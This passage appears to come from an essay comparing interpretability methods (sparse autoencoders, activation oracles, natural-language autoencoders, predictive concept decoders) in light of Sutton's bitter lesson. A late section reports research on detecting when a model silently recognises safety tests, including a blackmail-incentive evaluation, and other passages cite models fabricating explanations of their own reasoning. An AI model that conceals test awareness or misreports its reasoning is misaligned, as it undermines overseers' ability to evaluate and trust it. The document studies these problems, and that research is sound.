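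Oracles' training is closer to their task, since they train on answering questions. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that they can train only on questions whose answers researchers can obtain.

The PCD is closer still in principle, because its designers want it to predict the target model's behaviour. In practice, it learns mostly from a proxy, because the first stage of training rewards it for predicting how human-written web pages continue. Huang and colleagues also tried rewarding it for matching the target model's own predictions. They expected this to help, but the results were slightly worse, and the interpretability of the concepts stopped improving sooner.

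Circuit analysis fits the scheme badly. It involves no training, but it also has no proxy objective, because the analyst works directly on the behaviour of interest.

The history of computer vision supports this distinction more than any other. But it isn't an argument against SAEs in general, because the criticism would only partly apply to an SAE trained on the target model's output.

### Human work for each new question

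Karvonen and colleagues complain that existing tools must be specially adapted to every new problem. To illustrate this, one of their experiments fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on one kind of bad advice, such as risky financial tips, mixed with ordinary conversations. An auditing agent then had to work out what the fine-tuning had changed.

An earlier tool for this job, the Activation Difference Lens, subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, then adds the difference back into the model at high strength to see what the model writes. The right strength varies from task to task, and finding it took about 100 trial outputs. Karvonen and colleagues gave the same difference to an oracle with one fixed question, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" This saved work, but agents with either tool scored about 2 out of 5, the mark for identifying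 the subject of the bad advice.

The other methods roughly fit the argument. Circuit analysis takes days or more for each behaviour. An SAE is trained and labelled only once, but for each new question someone has to find the relevant latents and check their labels, which AxBench showed to be unreliable. An NLA doesn't need a question, though someone has to choose the layer and tokens and read the descriptions. A PCD needs only a question, but the wording matters. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings in their jailbreak tests and kept the best one for each combination of method and jailbreak.

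This distinction separates the methods better than the others, but it is only loosely connected to Sutton's lesson. In his examples, people did the manual work while building the system. A chess program with hand-written rules needs no human help to handle a new position, but such programs still lost to ones that searched more.

A defender could reply that any method that needs human hours for every question will fall behind, because those hours don't get cheaper the way computation does. That seems right as long as people do the work, but language models can also search through latents, compare labels and test hypotheses. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit, an agent used the SAE without human help during the investigation. The SAE still didn't reliably improve the agent's results, so the problem there was how little the SAE revealed rather than the labour of using it. As agents improve,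 the amount of handwork a tool needs will probably matter less in comparisons.

### Improvement without redesign

Sutton's own explanation is about methods that improve with more computation. The equivalent test for an interpretability method is to keep its design fixed, add only computation and data, and measure whether it gets better at what users want. The design must stay fixed because almost any method improves if clever people keep redesigning it.

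But a method can improve with more computation and still not overtake another. Suppose one method scores 0.60 and gains 0.02 with every tenfold increase in computation, while a second scores 0.40 and gains 0.06. Both reach 0.70 after five increases, or 100,000 times the original computation. If the second method stops improving after three, it stays at 0.58, below the first method's starting score. A forecast therefore needs both starting scores, both rates of improvement and a rough estimate of when the gains will stop.

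Circuit analysis does badly on this test because it is limited by the analyst's time. Researchers can use computation to make the analyst's job easier by training models with simpler circuits, but someone still has to study each circuit. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that larger models trained this way offer a better trade-off between capability and simplicity.

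SAE reconstruction improves predictably, but nobody has shown that usefulness improves with it. In one encouraging comparison, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs and PCDs on the same web text and measured how well a label for each latent or concept predicted when it was active. PCDs did better with fewer than 36 million tokens of training. After that, SAEs with 50 active latents overtook them, largely because the PCDs stopped improving at around 100 million tokens.

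Huang and colleagues then trained SAEs to preserve the target model's output, and these levelled off too. They suspect that predicting output is too easy an objective, so further training stops improving the encoder. If so, an objective closer to the task can scale worse than a proxy, contrary to what the history of computer vision would suggest.

This result deserves some caution because high label scores don't show that a latent matters to the target model, and the largest run used only 144 million tokens. PCDs also kept getting better at answering questions with more training. On the most complicated jailbreak, the PCD began to recognise the harmful request only at about 72 million training tokens, the most used in that test.

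Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles improved with more data, but over a narrow range of dataset sizes. Bauer and colleagues believe the largest gains will come from a better unsupervised training task, if anyone can find one that scales. That would be a redesign, so their belief isn't evidence that the present design will keep improving. NLAs became somewhat more informative with training but made false claims about as often.

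| Distinction | Circuit analysis | SAE with explainer | Oracle | NLA | PCD | Separates SAEs from verbalizers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the parameters | People | Training | Training | Training | Training | No |
| Built-in assumptions | New ones for each circuit | Many | Many | Many | Most of all | No |
| Training objective | None | Proxy | Near the task | Proxy | Partly near the task | No, NLAs join SAEs |
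| Human work per question | Days or more | Finding and checking latents | Wording a question | Reading descriptions | Wording a question | Roughly |
| Useful results improve with compute alone | Hardly | Unknown | Over a short range | Slightly | Yes, with signs of a plateau | Not on present evidence |

The argument needs the distinction between methods that keep improving without redesign and methods that don't, because only this distinction bears directly on which method will win. Under it, the claim that scalable methods overtake the rest becomes true almost by definition, given enough time. The other two premises become forecasts that SAEs will stop becoming more useful and that verbalizers will keep doing so. Whether SAEs are hand-engineered then matters only as a clue to how they will scale.

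### Is sparsity about the model or the reader?

The best clue of this kind is the SAE's built-in sparsity, which researchers justify in two ways, though the equations are the same. One justification is the assumption that the target model's features are directions and only a few are present at once. The other is that a reader can examine a few dozen active latents but not thousands.

Steinhardt takes the second view. Huang and colleagues note that if a person took the place of the PCD's decoder, training would make the concepts legible to people. On this account, linear directions work because they give a short summary that people can examine, not because they are the "true" structure of the model's representations. Designers could then replace the list with anything people find more useful. Steinhardt suggests rewarding an interpretability assistant for how well people perform with its help,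 using another language model to stand in for the people.

Gao, who led the OpenAI interpretability team's work on SAEs for GPT-4, treats sparsity as a crude guess about the model's real concepts. He thinks it can't identify those concepts by itself, but that SAE latents are closer to them than neurons are. His team has since added a second guess, that concepts also interact sparsely, by training language models in which most weights are zero.

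In these models, about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (the numbers a head works with) can explain a behaviour roughly as complex as the name-completion task. The heads in the 2022 circuit had 64 channels each, more than 1,500 in total. Gao reports that researchers can often fully understand one of the new circuits in a day's work. He sees the circuits' simplicity as a sign that the added constraint brings them closer to the true concepts.

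The comparison is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because the circuits come from different models. A network that has to be sparse will have simple circuits whether or not ordinary networks do. Gao acknowledges this problem but expects his team to be able to extend the technique to existing models. OpenAI also found that, at a fixed size, sparser models were less capable. If networks naturally formed simple, sparse circuits, one might expect the constraint to reduce capability only slightly, though sparse networks may just be harder to train.

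Critics of this strategy object that guessing at a model's concepts gives researchers too little feedback, because a wrong guess produces a mess that doesn't show which guess to try next. Gao replies that sparsity alone could easily have produced random rubbish, yet SAEs found interpretable latents. This is a fair reply to the strongest form of the objection, that researchers can make no progress until their guess is nearly perfect. But SAEs trained on randomised models also have latents with high-scoring labels, so interpretable latents are only modest evidence that the guess is right.

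The verdict on SAEs depends on which justification for sparsity one accepts. As an assumption about the model, sparsity falls under Sutton's warning, and the evidence of unstable dictionaries and curved concepts counts against it. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that even perfect reconstruction at a fixed level of sparsity wouldn't determine a unique set of features. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq argues that the features a model thinks in needn't form a dictionary for its activations. If he is right, a larger SAE could produce a better dictionary without necessarily finding those features. The sparsity assumption could still be worth keeping, as convolution was.

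Most of these objections don't apply if sparsity is treated as something human readers need. Two sparse descriptions of the same model can differ, as two good indexes to the same book can, and neither has to be the true one. The requirement also doesn't rely on any knowledge about language or neural networks that more computation could replace. It will apply for as long as people are the readers, as will the similar requirement that NLAs write in English.

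On this view, a reader could complain that human needs have too little influence on how SAEs are trained. This is the opposite of the bitter-lesson criticism, which would be that SAEs contain too much human knowledge.

### Applying the lesson without ground truth

In Sutton's examples, researchers could tell which method worked better, but there is no general ground truth for what an activation contains, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers can still use more computation to optimize a proxy, but they may not notice when it stops tracking what they want.

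The lack of a score matters even when people use the lesson to defend interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes sceptics who think the lesson dooms interpretability as a whole, because customised systems always lose to simple ones at scale. Potts denies that interpretability has to produce customised systems. His example is positional encoding, the method by which a language model keeps track of word order. Researchers studied how the original scheme failed and designed better ones, which helped models handle much longer texts. The example answers these sceptics, but in that case researchers could measure whether the models had improved. It doesn't help anyone decide which of two explanations of an activation is true.

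Without a reliable score, a built-in restriction may be worth having because it limits the ways a tool can go wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this point against their own method, the NLA, whose verbalizer is a whole language model and so could draw conclusions that go beyond anything in the activation. SAEs and probes are simple linear operations, which "presumably have less capacity to hallucinate". A latent's score can be high for the wrong reason, but it can't contain invented details as a written explanation can.

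Oracles can produce fabricated explanations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues questioned one about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation about keeping brand names memorable. They find such fabrications harder to recognise in oracles than in NLAs, because the question gives the oracle material to base them on.

The word "presumably" is appropriate, since they didn't test the claim. An SAE's user also reads labels, which can be wrong. But the same label applies to every text, so researchers only have to correct it once, whereas a verbalizer can make a new mistake in every description. The SAE's advantage is therefore more that its errors are easier to find than that its output is true. However, a linear method may miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

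Advocates of training verbalizers can reply that interpretability has more scores than this suggests. In one test, Huang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for prime numbers it didn't know, such as the 9,973rd. It answered correctly once they added a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer, but when asked how, it tended to make up a clever calculation. PCDs and a LatentQA verbalizer revealed the shortcut far more often than the model did. The researchers could check these explanations because they had planted the shortcut themselves. However, the verbalizers read activations from the message that contained the shortcut, so they may have succeeded by text inversion.

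Another case with better support is Llama's frequent error of saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the PCD what the model was thinking about besides numbers, its answers mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Meng and colleagues had already found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error, so the PCD's answers about dates agree with an experiment that changed the model's behaviour.

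Researchers can even test claims about beliefs they can't observe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises safety tests without saying so. They ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response and counted a response if any description referred to a test. Then they checked whether the count changed as it should in three situations:

- **Tests and real use.** The NLA reported awareness in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of them about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested.
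- **Steering.** On all six evaluations they tried, adding a vector for being tested raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- **Realism.** When Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These results support the direction of the NLA's reports but not their exact level. In a test that gives the model an incentive to commit blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness than was explicit in the model's output.

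Gao suggests stricter tests, such as replacing a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations, much as Paulo and Belrose did, or removing everything outside a proposed circuit and checking that the behaviour remains. He says every existing method scores zero on the strongest such tests researchers can devise, so the field has to use weaker ones. He thinks this is healthy because it leaves plenty of room for measurable progress.

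Weak metrics can also become easier to score well on as models grow. A common test inserts a reconstruction into the target model and measures how much the output changes. Bushnaq points out that the same change in output probably reflects far more lost structure in a larger model. Destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might badly alter its output, but GPT-4 might still get many common predictions right with only 5% of its circuits intact. A method could therefore score just as well on larger models while explaining less of what they do.

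Huang and colleagues' most promising proposal is to train on interventions. An agent would receive a description of a behaviour and choose which neurons to switch off. Its reward would depend on how much the behaviour changed, with a penalty for disturbing anything else. This task meets Steinhardt's condition that success should require knowledge of the network's internal structure. Predicting behaviour meets it less clearly, because a verbalizer that starts as a copy of the target model can often predict what the target will do by doing the same thing itself. That wouldn't tell it which neurons to switch off. If researchers can build such intervention tasks at scale, Sutton's lesson should apply to them much as it did to chess, and the most successful method would be whichever learns best from the reward, whether or not it contains a sparse dictionary.
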